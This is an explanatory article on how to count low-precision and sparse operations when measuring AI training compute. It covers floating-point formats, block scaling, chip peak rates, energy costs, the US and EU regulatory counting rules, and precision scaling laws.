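# How to count low-precision and sparse operations when measuring AI compute

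## What is being counted, and what do precision and sparsity change?

In artificial intelligence, compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train or run a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers written in a binary form of scientific notation. Analysts use FLOP totals to compare models and track the industry's growth. In regulation, the United States uses chip speed to decide which chips need an export license, and the European Union attaches legal duties to models whose training took more than a set number of operations.

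Counting operations works best when they are all similar, and they have become less so. Chips that once multiplied 32-bit numbers now also multiply 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit ones, and the shorter the numbers, the more operations a chip completes per second. Some chips also skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern (2:4 structured sparsity), and manufacturers then quote a speed that includes the skipped operations. Official rules differ on how to count operations on shorter numbers. US export controls multiply a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. The European Commission's guidance on training compute counts every operation once, whatever its bit length.

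### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point number has three fields: one bit for the sign, some bits for a power of two (the exponent), and some bits for a fraction (the mantissa). For ordinary values the chip reads them as

$$\text{value} = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\text{exponent} - \text{bias}} \times \left(1 + \frac{\text{mantissa}}{2^m}\right)$$

where m is the number of mantissa bits and the bias is a fixed offset that makes negative powers possible.

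NVIDIA's *Using FP8 and FP4 with Transformer Engine* uses the number 0.3952, or 1.5808 × 2⁻², to compare formats. The 8-bit format E4M3 has four exponent bits, three mantissa bits and a bias of 7. Three mantissa bits can express the fractional part only in eighths, so 0.5808 rounds to 5/8. The chip therefore stores 0 for the sign, 5 for the exponent (−2 + 7) and 5 for the mantissa, or 0 0101 101 in bits. These bits decode to 1.625 × 2⁻² = 0.40625, an error of just under 3%.

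The same number comes out differently elsewhere:

| Format | Sign + exponent + mantissa bits | Largest value | 0.3952 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 + 8 + 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.39520001 |
| TF32 | 1 + 8 + 10 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.39526 |
| FP16 | 1 + 5 + 10 | 65,504 | 0.39526 |
| BF16 | 1 + 8 + 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.39453 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 + 5 + 2 | 57,344 | 0.375 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 + 4 + 3 | 448 | 0.40625 |
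| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 + 2 + 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| INT8 | 8-bit whole number | 127 × scale | 0.3937 (scale 1/127) |

NVIDIA's *TensorFloat-32 in the A100 GPU Accelerates AI Training, HPC up to 20x* compares a number format to a ruler. The exponent bits set the ruler's length, which is the format's range, and the mantissa bits set how fine its marks are, which is the format's precision. BF16 keeps the range of FP32 but has much less precision. FP16 is more precise than BF16 but has a much smaller range, so small gradients (the correction signals that training computes) can fall outside it unless the software scales them first.

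TF32 exists only inside the multiplier. According to NVIDIA, the chip keeps 32-bit numbers in memory, rounds them to TF32 just before multiplying, and adds the products in FP32. Despite the name, the multiplier works on 19-bit numbers, so TF32 is awkward for any rule that assumes an operation has a single bit length.

Engineers at NVIDIA, Arm and Intel jointly proposed the two FP8 formats. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic et al., 2022) recommended E4M3 for a model's weights (its learned parameters) and activations (the intermediate values it computes), and E5M2 for gradients, which need more range and tolerate lower precision.

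INT8 has no exponent. Its values are evenly spaced whole numbers, which the software multiplies by a scale factor to recover real values. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) writes this as z = s·ẑ + b, where z is the real value, ẑ the integer, s the scale and b an optional offset. Floating-point values are closer together near zero. In E4M3, they are about 0.03 apart around 0.4, but 32 apart between 256 and 448. Strictly speaking, an INT8 multiplication is not a FLOP, though compute totals sometimes count integer operations as FLOPs.

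### Block scaling

FP4 is not useful on its own because its only non-negative values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and any number with a magnitude below 0.25 rounds to zero. The remedy is to store one scale factor with each small group of numbers. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) defines such a block as k elements plus one shared scale X, so that each element Pᵢ represents the value X·Pᵢ.

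The two relevant versions are MXFP4 and NVFP4. MXFP4 is part of an Open Compute Project industry standard, version 1.1.0 of which was released in October 2026. It groups 32 elements under an 8-bit scale that can only be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 groups 16 elements under an E4M3 scale and adds one FP32 factor for the whole array. Suppose the largest value in a block is 1.2, so the ideal scale is 1.2 / 6 = 0.2. MXFP4 has to use 0.25, so 0.3952 becomes 0.375 and 1.2 becomes 1.0. With the array-wide factor at 1, NVFP4 can use 0.203125, and the same two numbers become 0.406 and 1.219.

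The scales stored with each block raise the average size of a "4-bit" number to 4.25 bits in MXFP4 and 4.5 bits in NVFP4, according to *MXCode* (Kolhe, Demirkiran and colleagues, 2026).

### Multiply-accumulates

Most of the arithmetic in a modern AI model is matrix multiplication. A layer holds a grid of weights. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the chip multiplies every weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. This pair of steps, called a multiply-accumulate, counts by convention as two operations. Multiplying an N × P matrix by a P × M matrix produces N × M outputs, each of which takes P multiplications and P − 1 additions, so the total is just under 2NPM.

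Not everyone counts a multiply and an add as two operations. Hardware usually performs them as a single instruction, and some authors and measuring tools count them as one, which halves their totals. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a large database of AI models, counts two in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* because chip specifications usually do.

*Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) reports that tensor contractions (matrix multiplications and their generalizations) made up 99.80% of the operations in one layer of BERT, an early language model, but only 61% of the running time. The remaining steps involve hardly any arithmetic, but the chip spends a long time moving data for them. An operation count can therefore ignore everything except matrix multiplication, but an estimate of running time has to include the other steps.

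Designers build models this way because large matrix multiplications keep a chip's arithmetic units busy instead of idle while data arrives from memory. When the side of a square matrix doubles, the arithmetic grows eightfold but the data only fourfold, as the online textbook How To Scale Your Model explains in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*.

An "FP8 operation" is named for the format of its inputs. Micikevicius and colleagues expected FP8 multiplications to produce results in higher precision, and NVIDIA's current chips accumulate the sum in higher precision and output it in FP32. So only one of the two operations in an FP8 multiply-accumulate, the multiplication, takes a pair of 8-bit inputs, which matters when weighting operations by bits.

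### Work and rate

FLOP is a quantity of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the rate at which a chip or cluster does that work. The two are often confused, partly because the abbreviations "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" differ by one capital letter. The guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* converts between them for an NVIDIA H100, a widely used data-center chip. The H100 has a peak of 989 trillion BF16 operations per second, so it can perform at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

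Precision changes how fast a chip performs operations but not how many a calculation requires. In an exercise from *All About Rooflines*, also part of How To Scale Your Model, multiplying a B × D matrix by a D × F matrix takes 2BDF operations in either BF16 or INT8. The chip in the exercise runs at 197 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 394 trillion in INT8, so the arithmetic takes half as long in INT8.

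The H100 shows the same doubling. *How fast can an LLM go?* lists its FP8 peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA's specification sheet gives the same figure for BF16, but with an asterisk for sparsity; the dense BF16 rate is half that. Without a further label, "1,979 teraFLOP/s" could therefore refer either to 8-bit multiplications that the chip performs or to 16-bit multiplications, half of which it skips.

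### Two routes to a training total

Developers often don't publish the number of operations in a training run, so outsiders estimate it. One method counts from the model:

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter per training token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiply-accumulate per token, which counts as 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the chip does two more matrix multiplications of the same size, one to compute how to change the weights and one to pass the error signal to the layer below, which adds 4 FLOP. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

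The formula is a rule of thumb. It leaves out the part of the attention mechanism that compares tokens with one another, which adds a fraction of roughly T/8D for texts of T tokens and a model of width D. With D at 8,000, this extra work matches the rest only at about 64,000 tokens. Some developers also repeat part of the forward pass to save memory, which pushes the operations that the chips perform from 6 per parameter toward 8. And in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, only the active parameters belong in the formula. (People call these models "sparse" too, but the unused parameters never enter the count, so this kind of sparsity inflates nothing.)

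None of these corrections involves precision. The formula has no term for it, and *Estimation*, Epoch AI's account of how it fills in the database, applies no multiplier for different number formats.

The other method starts from the hardware:

$$\text{training compute} \approx \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilization}$$

Utilization is the share of the peak that the run achieves, which Epoch AI puts at typically 30–50% for large distributed runs. Precision affects this estimate through the peak. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older NVIDIA chip). OpenAI did not state the number format. Epoch AI assumed FP16 because a major company trained the model in 2020, used the matching peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and a utilization of 0.3, and got 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Assuming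 a different format would have changed the peak, and therefore the total, for the same training run. Epoch AI prefers to count from the model when it can, mainly because utilization is often a guess.

### Several formats in one run

A training run rarely uses a single number format, because mixed-precision training uses different formats for different steps. According to NVIDIA's documentation, its Transformer Engine library for low-precision training runs the large matrix multiplications of linear layers in FP8 or FP4, runs attention in a wider format by default, and uses FP32 for some steps, such as the division inside normalization layers.

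Training software usually stores the weights twice. The optimizer (the routine that adjusts the weights) updates a master copy in FP32, and the software makes a low-precision copy from it for the multiplications. The master copy is needed because low precision can lose small updates. Neighboring BF16 values near 1.0 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a BF16 weight of 1.0 gives 1.0 again, no matter how many times the update is repeated.

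Even a "4-bit" training run uses several precisions. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. It kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, attention and embeddings in BF16 or FP32, and the optimizer state in FP32. NVIDIA also trained an FP8 version for comparison, and the model formula gives about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for each run.

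### The same chips for the same month

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of peak. In BF16, they perform 1.03 × 10²⁴ operations. In FP8, at 40% of the FP8 peak, they perform 2.05 × 10²⁴. The FP8 figure is a little high because the steps that stay in wider formats don't speed up. The additional operations are real, so a 70-billion-parameter model could train on about 4.9 trillion tokens in FP8, compared with 2.4 trillion in BF16.

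Equal counting makes the FP8 run twice as large. Bit-length weighting makes the two runs the same size, because the FP8 run does twice the operations at half the bits. With 4-bit numbers, the higher speed and shorter bit length don't always cancel out. NVIDIA lists FP4 at four times the BF16 rate on its GB200 chip, which offsets the shorter bit length, but at six times on the GB300. An hour of FP4 at peak on the GB300 would therefore count as 1.5 times an hour of BF16 under bit-length weighting, and six times under equal counting. Which figure better measures compute depends on what the chip gave up to run faster and how much the extra operations improved the model.

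## Why can a chip do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter?

A chip has a limited area of silicon and a limited power supply, and an operation on shorter numbers needs less of both. How much less depends on the circuit. As numbers get shorter, multipliers shrink fastest, wires and memory shrink in proportion to the number of bits, and the circuits that add up the results shrink much less.

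### Multipliers

Hardware multiplies binary numbers much as people do long multiplication: it produces one row for each digit of the second number, then adds the rows. *Neural Network Quantization & Number Formats From First Principles* (Patel, 2024) describes an n-bit multiplier as essentially n copies of an n-bit adder. Since the work of adding two numbers grows with n, the work of multiplying them grows with n². Halving the length of both inputs therefore cuts the work of a multiplication to about a quarter.

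In a floating-point multiplication, only the mantissas go through this process. The chip adds the exponents, which takes little circuitry. The multiplied numbers are one bit longer than the stored mantissas, because the leading 1 isn't stored but is still part of the multiplication. Their lengths are 24 bits for FP32, 11 for FP16, 8 for BF16, 4 for FP8 (E4M3) and 2 for FP4, and the squares of these lengths are 576, 121, 64, 16 and 4. A BF16 multiplier is therefore roughly half the size of an FP16 one, although both formats have 16 bits. In *ML*, a talk on Google's TPU chips, Jouppi (2024) says this saving was one reason Google built its second TPU around BF16 inputs.

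### Wires and memory

Chips can usually do twice as many operations per second each time the bit length is halved, although they could do about four times as many if multipliers were the only constraint. The design in *MFSA* (Wang, Bishop and Li, 2026) helps to explain the difference. Each of its processing elements has one 24 × 24-bit multiplier, big enough for FP32, which can split into smaller ones. The multiplier has enough area for nine BF16 multiplications, 36 in FP8 or 144 in FP4, but it performs only two, four and eight because the links that deliver its inputs are as wide as one FP32 number. They can carry only two BF16 numbers at a time, four FP8 numbers or eight FP4 numbers.

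A designer could widen the links, but the registers and memory behind them would then also have to deliver more bits per second. In *INT v.s. FP*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) modeled a chip whose 4-bit rate is exactly twice its 8-bit rate. They chose this ratio to match the communication bandwidth.

Moving data and issuing instructions also use a lot of energy. According to *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* (Patel and Chen, 2025), a GPU uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to issue an instruction, but only 1.5 to perform a simple 16-bit floating-point operation. NVIDIA therefore added Tensor Cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers per instruction. Memory has been harder to improve. Jouppi estimates that computation takes about a third as much energy as it did in 2014, while reading on-chip memory takes about the same amount. A Google comparison of 45 nm and 7 nm chips,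 summarized by Cadence, found that memory access had improved by 1.3 to 2.4 times. The energy needed to move a number is proportional to its bit length, not to the square of its bit length, so the more energy a chip spends on moving data, the closer its total energy use comes to being proportional to bit length.

### Accumulation

The running sum needs more precision than the inputs because small additions would otherwise be lost to rounding, which is also why the optimizer needs an FP32 master copy of the weights. One output of a large matrix multiplication in GPT-3, a 2020 language model, is the sum of 12,288 products. In E4M3, adding a product of 10 to a sum of 256 would still give 256.

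Floating-point addition also takes several steps. The chip has to compare the exponents, shift one mantissa to line up with the other, add them, shift the result back into standard form and round it. *PokeBNN* (Zhang, Lew and Zhang, 2021) reproduced figures for 7 nm chips in which an FP32 addition uses 0.38 picojoules, nearly twice the 0.21 picojoules of a BF16 multiplication. *MX-Like Tensor Core for LLM Inference with NPU Integration* (2026) found that the accumulator took up 39–66% of the arithmetic circuits' area across a range of low-precision formats.

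Designers save chip area by adding several products together first, then aligning and rounding once. Wang and colleagues found that separate multiply-add units took 1.5 times the area of a combined unit in BF16 and 4.5 times in FP4, where the combined unit handles eight products at once.

Some chips also keep running sums in less than full FP32 precision. Patel and Chen report that the H100's FP8 circuits keep only about 22 bits of the running sum, so software has to periodically move partial sums to the chip's ordinary cores to protect training accuracy. *MIAO* (2026) searched for narrower formats for the products and running sums. The formats it selected raised perplexity, a measure of a language model's prediction error, by at most about 1% beyond the effect of shortening the inputs.

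Block scaling requires extra circuits. Multiplying by a power of two, as MXFP4 requires, only changes the exponent of the sum, but NVFP4's fractional scales need an extra multiplier. In the design by Wang and colleagues, supporting both kinds of scale added 11.8% to the area of an array that already handled FP8 and FP4.

### Energy and area by format

The table gives the energy of one multiply-accumulate in picojoules. The first two columns, from Zhang and colleagues, cover only the multiplication and an addition in the same format. The 45 nm figures date from a 2014 talk by Mark Horowitz, and Google had published the 7 nm figures by 2021. The last column comes from a recent simulation by Wang and colleagues of a complete array, including its registers and wiring, on an older manufacturing process. The columns are therefore useful for comparing formats but not chips.

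| Format | 45 nm, arithmetic only | 7 nm, arithmetic only | 28 nm, complete array |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 4.6 | 1.69 | 7.4 |
| FP16 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 3.7 |
| BF16 | – | 0.32 | 3.6 |
| FP8 | – | – | 1.8 |
| FP4 | – | – | 0.9 |
| INT8 | 0.23 | 0.077 | 3.4 |

Going from BF16 to INT8 cuts the energy per operation to about a quarter, counting only the arithmetic. In the complete array, halving the length of the floating-point format halves the energy per operation, because the array does twice as many operations per second and draws about 1.85 watts in every floating-point format.

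Chen and colleagues also found a saving of about half, with NVFP4 circuits in their model needing 55% of the energy and 54% of the area of 8-bit MXFP8 circuits at the same throughput. *MX-Like Tensor Core for LLM Inference with NPU Integration* found a smaller saving in area. Its most efficient FP4 design used 59% of the power of its FP8 baseline, but 86% of the area.

Two operations of the same bit length can differ in energy use by nearly a factor of two, depending on what the chip was designed for. Chen and colleagues put a block-scaled INT8 unit at 63% of the energy of its FP8 counterpart, while in the array by Wang and colleagues INT8 uses nearly twice as much as FP8. The results differ because Chen and colleagues modeled circuits built for integers, which can add products without first aligning them. Wang and colleagues reused floating-point multipliers, and a multiplier slot sized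 for E4M3's 4-bit mantissas is too small for an 8-bit integer.

### Peak rates by chip

A chip's peak rate is the number of operations per clock cycle times the clock speed. The A100, for example, performs 2,048 dense 16-bit operations per cycle in each of its 108 multiprocessors. At 1.41 GHz, that comes to 312 trillion per second.

The table lists dense peaks in trillions of operations per second. A dash means the chip's matrix units don't support the format. The rates for Google's TPU7x and Amazon's Trainium3 are relative to BF16 and come from Wang and colleagues, who compiled them from the makers' documentation.

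| Chip | FP16/BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 (FP16 only) | – | – | – |
| A100 | 312 | – | – | 624 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 1,979 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | about 190 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 250 |
| TPU7x | 1× | 2× | – | – |
| Trainium3 | 1× | 4× | 4× | – |

The H100 figures are half the sparse rates on NVIDIA's (2023) datasheet. The B200 and B300 figures come from NVIDIA's published specifications for eight-chip boards. The 16-bit and FP8 rates are about 11% higher in NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks. NVIDIA also advertises 50,000 for FP4 inference on Rubin, but that is a sparse rate.

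From the A100 to the B200, every halving of bit length doubles the rate. The pattern ends with the B300, which runs FP4 at three times its FP8 rate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that, to make this gain, Nvidia reduced the throughput of INT8 and FP64, the 64-bit format that scientific simulations use. INT8 fell by about 96% from the B200 to the B300, and FP64 fell from 37 trillion operations per second to 1.25 trillion. Rubin restores FP64 to 33 trillion but leaves INT8 at 250 trillion.

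Rubin also runs FP8 at 4.4 times its BF16 rate, so an hour of FP8 at peak counts as 2.2 hours of BF16 at peak under bit-length weighting.

On other chips, halving the length of the numbers does not double the speed. Trainium3 is no faster in FP4 than in FP8, and Tesla's Dojo chip runs FP8 at its BF16 rate, so on these chips the shorter format saves only memory and data movement. The speed of six-bit numbers (FP6) depends heavily on how the circuits are laid out. NVIDIA's B200 runs FP6 at the same speed as FP8, while AMD's CDNA4 chips run it twice as fast as FP8. Patel and Chen believe that NVIDIA's FP6 shares circuits with FP8, whereas AMD's shares them with FP4.

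A chip's rate in a given format also depends partly on what its maker expected customers to use. NVIDIA introduced INT4 in its Turing chips, but according to Patel and Chen, methods for using it in language models arrived only four years later, after NVIDIA had dropped it from the H100's main matrix instruction.

### Bit operations and arithmetic computation effort

Researchers who design low-precision models often want a measure of cost that doesn't depend on a particular chip. One such measure is the bit-operation count (BOPs). *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?* (2026), a comparison of number formats for models that classify sleep stages, defines it as

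$$\text{BOPs} = \sum_{\ell} \text{MACs}_\ell \times b_{w,\ell} \times b_{a,\ell}$$

where MACs is the number of multiply-accumulates in layer ℓ, and the two b terms are the bit lengths of its weights and activations. A multiply-accumulate on two 8-bit numbers counts as 64 bit operations, and one on a 4-bit weight and an 8-bit activation counts as 32. The paper describes the total as a proxy for compute cost, not a measurement of time or energy.

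Zhang and colleagues introduced arithmetic computation effort (ACE), which also multiplies the two bit lengths. They derived it from the hardware, where multiplying an i-bit integer by a j-bit integer and adding the result to a running total activates about i × j bit-adders, the small circuits that make up a multiplier. They apply the same formula to floating-point numbers without separating the mantissa from the exponent.

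The reported correlation between ACE and the 7 nm energy figures is 0.992, compared with 0.703 for an older measure. This gap overstates ACE's advantage, because the older measure gives 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point operations the same weight. Plain bit length has a correlation of 0.985 with the same figures, so the energy ratios are better evidence for a quadratic rule. A BF16 multiply-accumulate took 4.2 times the energy of an INT8 one, where ACE predicts 4 and bit length predicts 2.

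That comparison pairs each multiplication with an equally short addition, but real chips accumulate in a longer format. *PikeLPN* (2024), which revised ACE to include steps it had left out, counts the two operations separately. For i-bit and j-bit numbers, it counts i × j − max(i, j) bit-adders for a multiplication and at most max(i, j) for an addition. With a 32-bit running sum, a multiply-accumulate then needs 240 + 32 = 272 bit-adders for 16-bit inputs, 56 + 32 = 88 for 8-bit inputs and 12 + 32 = 44 for 4-bit inputs. The table compares the three weightings, with a 16-bit operation set to 1.

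| Input bits | Linear (bit length) | Quadratic (BOPs, ACE) | Multiplication plus 32-bit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

In the last column, the figure falls by about two-thirds from 16 to 8 bits but only by half from 8 to 4 bits, because the 32-bit addition makes up most of what is left. These figures are for integers, and the savings are smaller for floating-point numbers because adding them takes more resources.

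The choice of weights matters most when a training run mixes formats. NVIDIA's 4-bit training run kept 16% of its linear layers in BF16. If all the linear layers were the same size, the BF16 layers would account for 16% of linear-layer operations under equal counting, 43% under linear weights and 75% under quadratic weights. Under quadratic weights, the average operation across all the linear layers would count as 54 bit operations, not far below the 64 for an all-FP8 run.

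## How much does a low-precision operation contribute to a trained model?

Arithmetic on shorter numbers is less exact, so a model trained in low precision can end up slightly worse than one trained with the same number of BF16 operations. Researchers usually measure the difference in loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. If an FP4 run needs 25% more operations than a BF16 run to reach the same loss, each FP4 operation is worth 1/1.25, or 0.8, of a BF16 operation. On the published evidence, an FP8 operation is worth about 0.9 of a BF16 operation or more, and an FP4 operation roughly 0.45 to 0.8. Weighting by bit length would give 0.5 for FP8 and 0.25 for FP4.

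### Effective parameters

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many small training runs in order to predict the loss of larger ones. The best-known form comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is a floor that no amount of training removes. The other letters are fitted constants.

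This law has no term for precision. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added one by treating a model trained in low precision as if it had fewer parameters:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,(1 - e^{-P_w/\gamma_w})(1 - e^{-P_a/\gamma_a})(1 - e^{-P_{kv}/\gamma_{kv}})$$

The three P terms are the bit lengths of the weights, the activations, and the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens. Each γ measures how sensitive that part of the model is to rounding. The fitted version also adds a constant to each exponent. With the published constants, the factors come out as follows:

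| Bit length | Weights | Activations | Keys and values | Effective share of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

A model with 1 billion parameters therefore performs like one with 830 million if trained in 8 bits, and like one with 190 million if trained in 4 bits. To match the 16-bit original, the 8-bit model needs 1.2 times as many parameters and the 4-bit model 5.2 times as many. Kumar and colleagues assumed that the compute an operation uses is proportional to its bit length. On that assumption, and with the same number of tokens, training the enlarged 8-bit model takes about 0.6 times as much compute as training the 16-bit original, and training the enlarged 4-bit model takes 1.3 times as much. They estimated that the best precision is 7–8 bits, whatever the compute budget. If the developer fixes the model's size in advance,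 however, the best precision rises slowly as the training data grows.

The evidence for 4 bits was thin. Kumar and colleagues trained 465 models, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters, on up to 26 billion tokens, and checked the predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They fitted the law to simulated integer rounding, rounded only in the forward pass, and used one scale factor for each array of activations. One outlier could stretch the scale for the entire array, which probably explains much of the 0.33 for activations. They warned that their constants were unlikely to be useful in other setups.

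### What later scaling laws changed

*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) replaced the single term for bit length with separate terms for exponent bits, mantissa bits and the size of the block that shares a scale factor. A law without the block-size term would make the same prediction for MXFP4 and NVFP4.

*Quartet* (2025) introduces a method for training in MXFP4 and tests it on four models of 30 to 200 million parameters and one of 7 billion. In its scaling law, rounding in the forward pass reduces the effective number of parameters, and rounding in the backward pass reduces the effective number of tokens. A developer can make up for either loss with a larger model or more data.

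Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that part of the damage is permanent. Their law is

$$L = \left(A(\rho_N N)^{-\alpha} + B(\rho_D D)^{-\beta}\right)^{\gamma} + \epsilon_f + \epsilon_b + E$$

where the two ρ terms shrink the effective parameters and tokens, and the two ε terms are errors from the forward and backward passes that don't fade with scale.

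They illustrate such an error with a single weight. Suppose its ideal value is 0.25, but the format can store only whole numbers. The best available choice is 0, with a squared error of 1/16. The optimizer updates a precise master copy of the weight but computes each gradient from the rounded copy. The gradient pushes the master copy up until it rounds to 1, then pushes it back down. The rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 indefinitely, so its average squared error stays at 3/16.

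Kim and colleagues fitted the law to 375 runs with 280 to 910 million parameters and up to 35.8 billion tokens. For NVFP4, the effective share of parameters is 0.92, compared with the 0.19 that the 2024 law gives for 4 bits. Almost no tokens are lost, and its permanent errors add about 0.023 to the loss. For MXFP8, the block-scaled version of FP8, the share is 0.99 and the permanent errors add less than 0.003.

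These constants translate into the extra tokens a low-precision run needs to match BF16. At 430 million parameters and 12.8 billion tokens, MXFP8 needs about 3% more tokens and NVFP4 about 22% more. At 910 million parameters and 29.9 billion tokens, MXFP8 still needs about 3% more, but NVFP4 needs 32% more, because the permanent error stays the same while the rest of the reducible loss shrinks.

Under this law, the best precision therefore rises with the compute budget. Assuming NVFP4 runs three times as fast as BF16 and MXFP8 runs 1.8 times as fast, Kim and colleagues predict that the forward pass should switch from NVFP4 to MXFP8 at around 10²⁰ FLOP, and the backward pass at around 5 × 10²² FLOP. Their largest run used about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the second prediction extrapolates to roughly 300 times that compute.

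### How 4-bit training works

Block scaling alone isn't enough to train a large model in FP4. Developers combine it with three other techniques and also have to choose the shape of the blocks.

**Stochastic rounding.** Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* gives the example of storing 3.2 in FP4, where the nearest available values are 3 and 4. Ordinary rounding always gives 3, and if the same error recurs over many steps, it pushes the weights in one direction. Stochastic rounding gives 3 with 80% probability and 4 with 20%, so the average is still 3.2. It makes individual values noisier, so NVIDIA's recipe uses it only for gradients, where a consistent bias does the most harm. *Quartet II* (2026) introduced a replacement, MS-EDEN, which rotates the values at random and then rescales each block to correct the average. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and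 colleagues, 2026) reports that MS-EDEN also removes the bias but adds less error than stochastic rounding.

**Random Hadamard transforms.** One very large number in a block forces a large scale factor, and the small numbers then round to zero. A Hadamard transform multiplies the block by a scaled matrix of plus and minus ones, which spreads the large number across the block. With 16 elements, a single 8 surrounded by zeros becomes sixteen values of 2 or −2. The software transforms both inputs of the matrix multiplication, so the two transforms cancel in the product. Random sign flips make a regular pattern of outliers less likely to survive.

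**Block shape.** The backward pass uses each weight matrix in transposed form. If a block covers 16 numbers in a row, transposing the matrix changes which numbers share a block, so the same weight can round to two different values. The gradients then belong to a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction. NVIDIA avoided this by using 16 × 16 blocks, which contain the same weights after transposing, but 256 weights must then share a scale. Kim and colleagues got a lower loss with blocks of 16, trying two scales for each block and keeping the more accurate one. Quantizing only the forward pass raised the loss by 0.94% with this method and by 1.22% with square blocks.

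NVIDIA reported in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* that training diverged (the loss rose sharply instead of falling) when every linear layer used FP4. The last few layers were the most sensitive to FP4. Agrusa and colleagues used a newer recipe to train an 8-billion-parameter model entirely in NVFP4, and it also diverged, after 300 billion tokens. A close variant of that recipe had worked without high-precision layers on small models and short runs.

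*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared the contributions of these techniques by removing them from an improved version of NVIDIA's recipe. The full recipe had a loss gap of 0.59%. The gap was 0.66% without stochastic rounding, 0.73% without Hadamard transforms, 0.75% without square blocks, and 0.91% without high precision in the last four layers.

### FP8 against BF16

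DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 largely in FP8, with a separate scale factor for each group of 128 activations and each 128 × 128 block of weights. According to its December 2024 technical report, the company had first trained two smaller mixture-of-experts models in both FP8 and BF16, one with about 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and the other with about 230 billion parameters on 0.9 trillion tokens. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss.

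DeepSeek described a loss difference below 0.25% as within the normal randomness of training. But when Agrusa and colleagues trained each of two models three times with the same recipe, each model's final losses differed by less than 0.07%. A difference below 0.25% could therefore still include a small real penalty from low precision.

### 4-bit runs

NVIDIA compared its 12-billion-parameter NVFP4 model, trained on 10 trillion tokens, with an FP8 version rather than a BF16 one. The NVFP4 loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run, but the gap widened to slightly above 1.5% near the end, when the learning rate (the size of each update) was falling. Average benchmark scores were nonetheless similar:

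| Benchmark category | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Math | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Code | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, the scores were 62.62 and 62.58. NVIDIA suspects that the lower coding score is noise.

That is plausible, but noise can also hide a real penalty. In three repeated runs of an 8-billion-parameter model by Agrusa and colleagues, the highest and lowest MMLU-Pro scores differed by 9.8%, and coding scores typically differed by 5.6%. Two runs with similar benchmark scores could therefore still differ moderately in quality. Loss varies much less between runs, so it is a better measure of small differences, although it is harder to say what a given difference in loss means for users.

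Agrusa and colleagues combined techniques from NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, *Quartet II* and other work, and trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each, keeping the last 15% of layers in BF16. The loss was within 1.2% of the BF16 loss for an 8-billion-parameter model, and within 0.81% for a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters active. With NVIDIA's recipe, the gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger.

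They also found that short experiments can be misleading. Weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens. The scaling-law experiments by Kim and colleagues all stopped before 36 billion.

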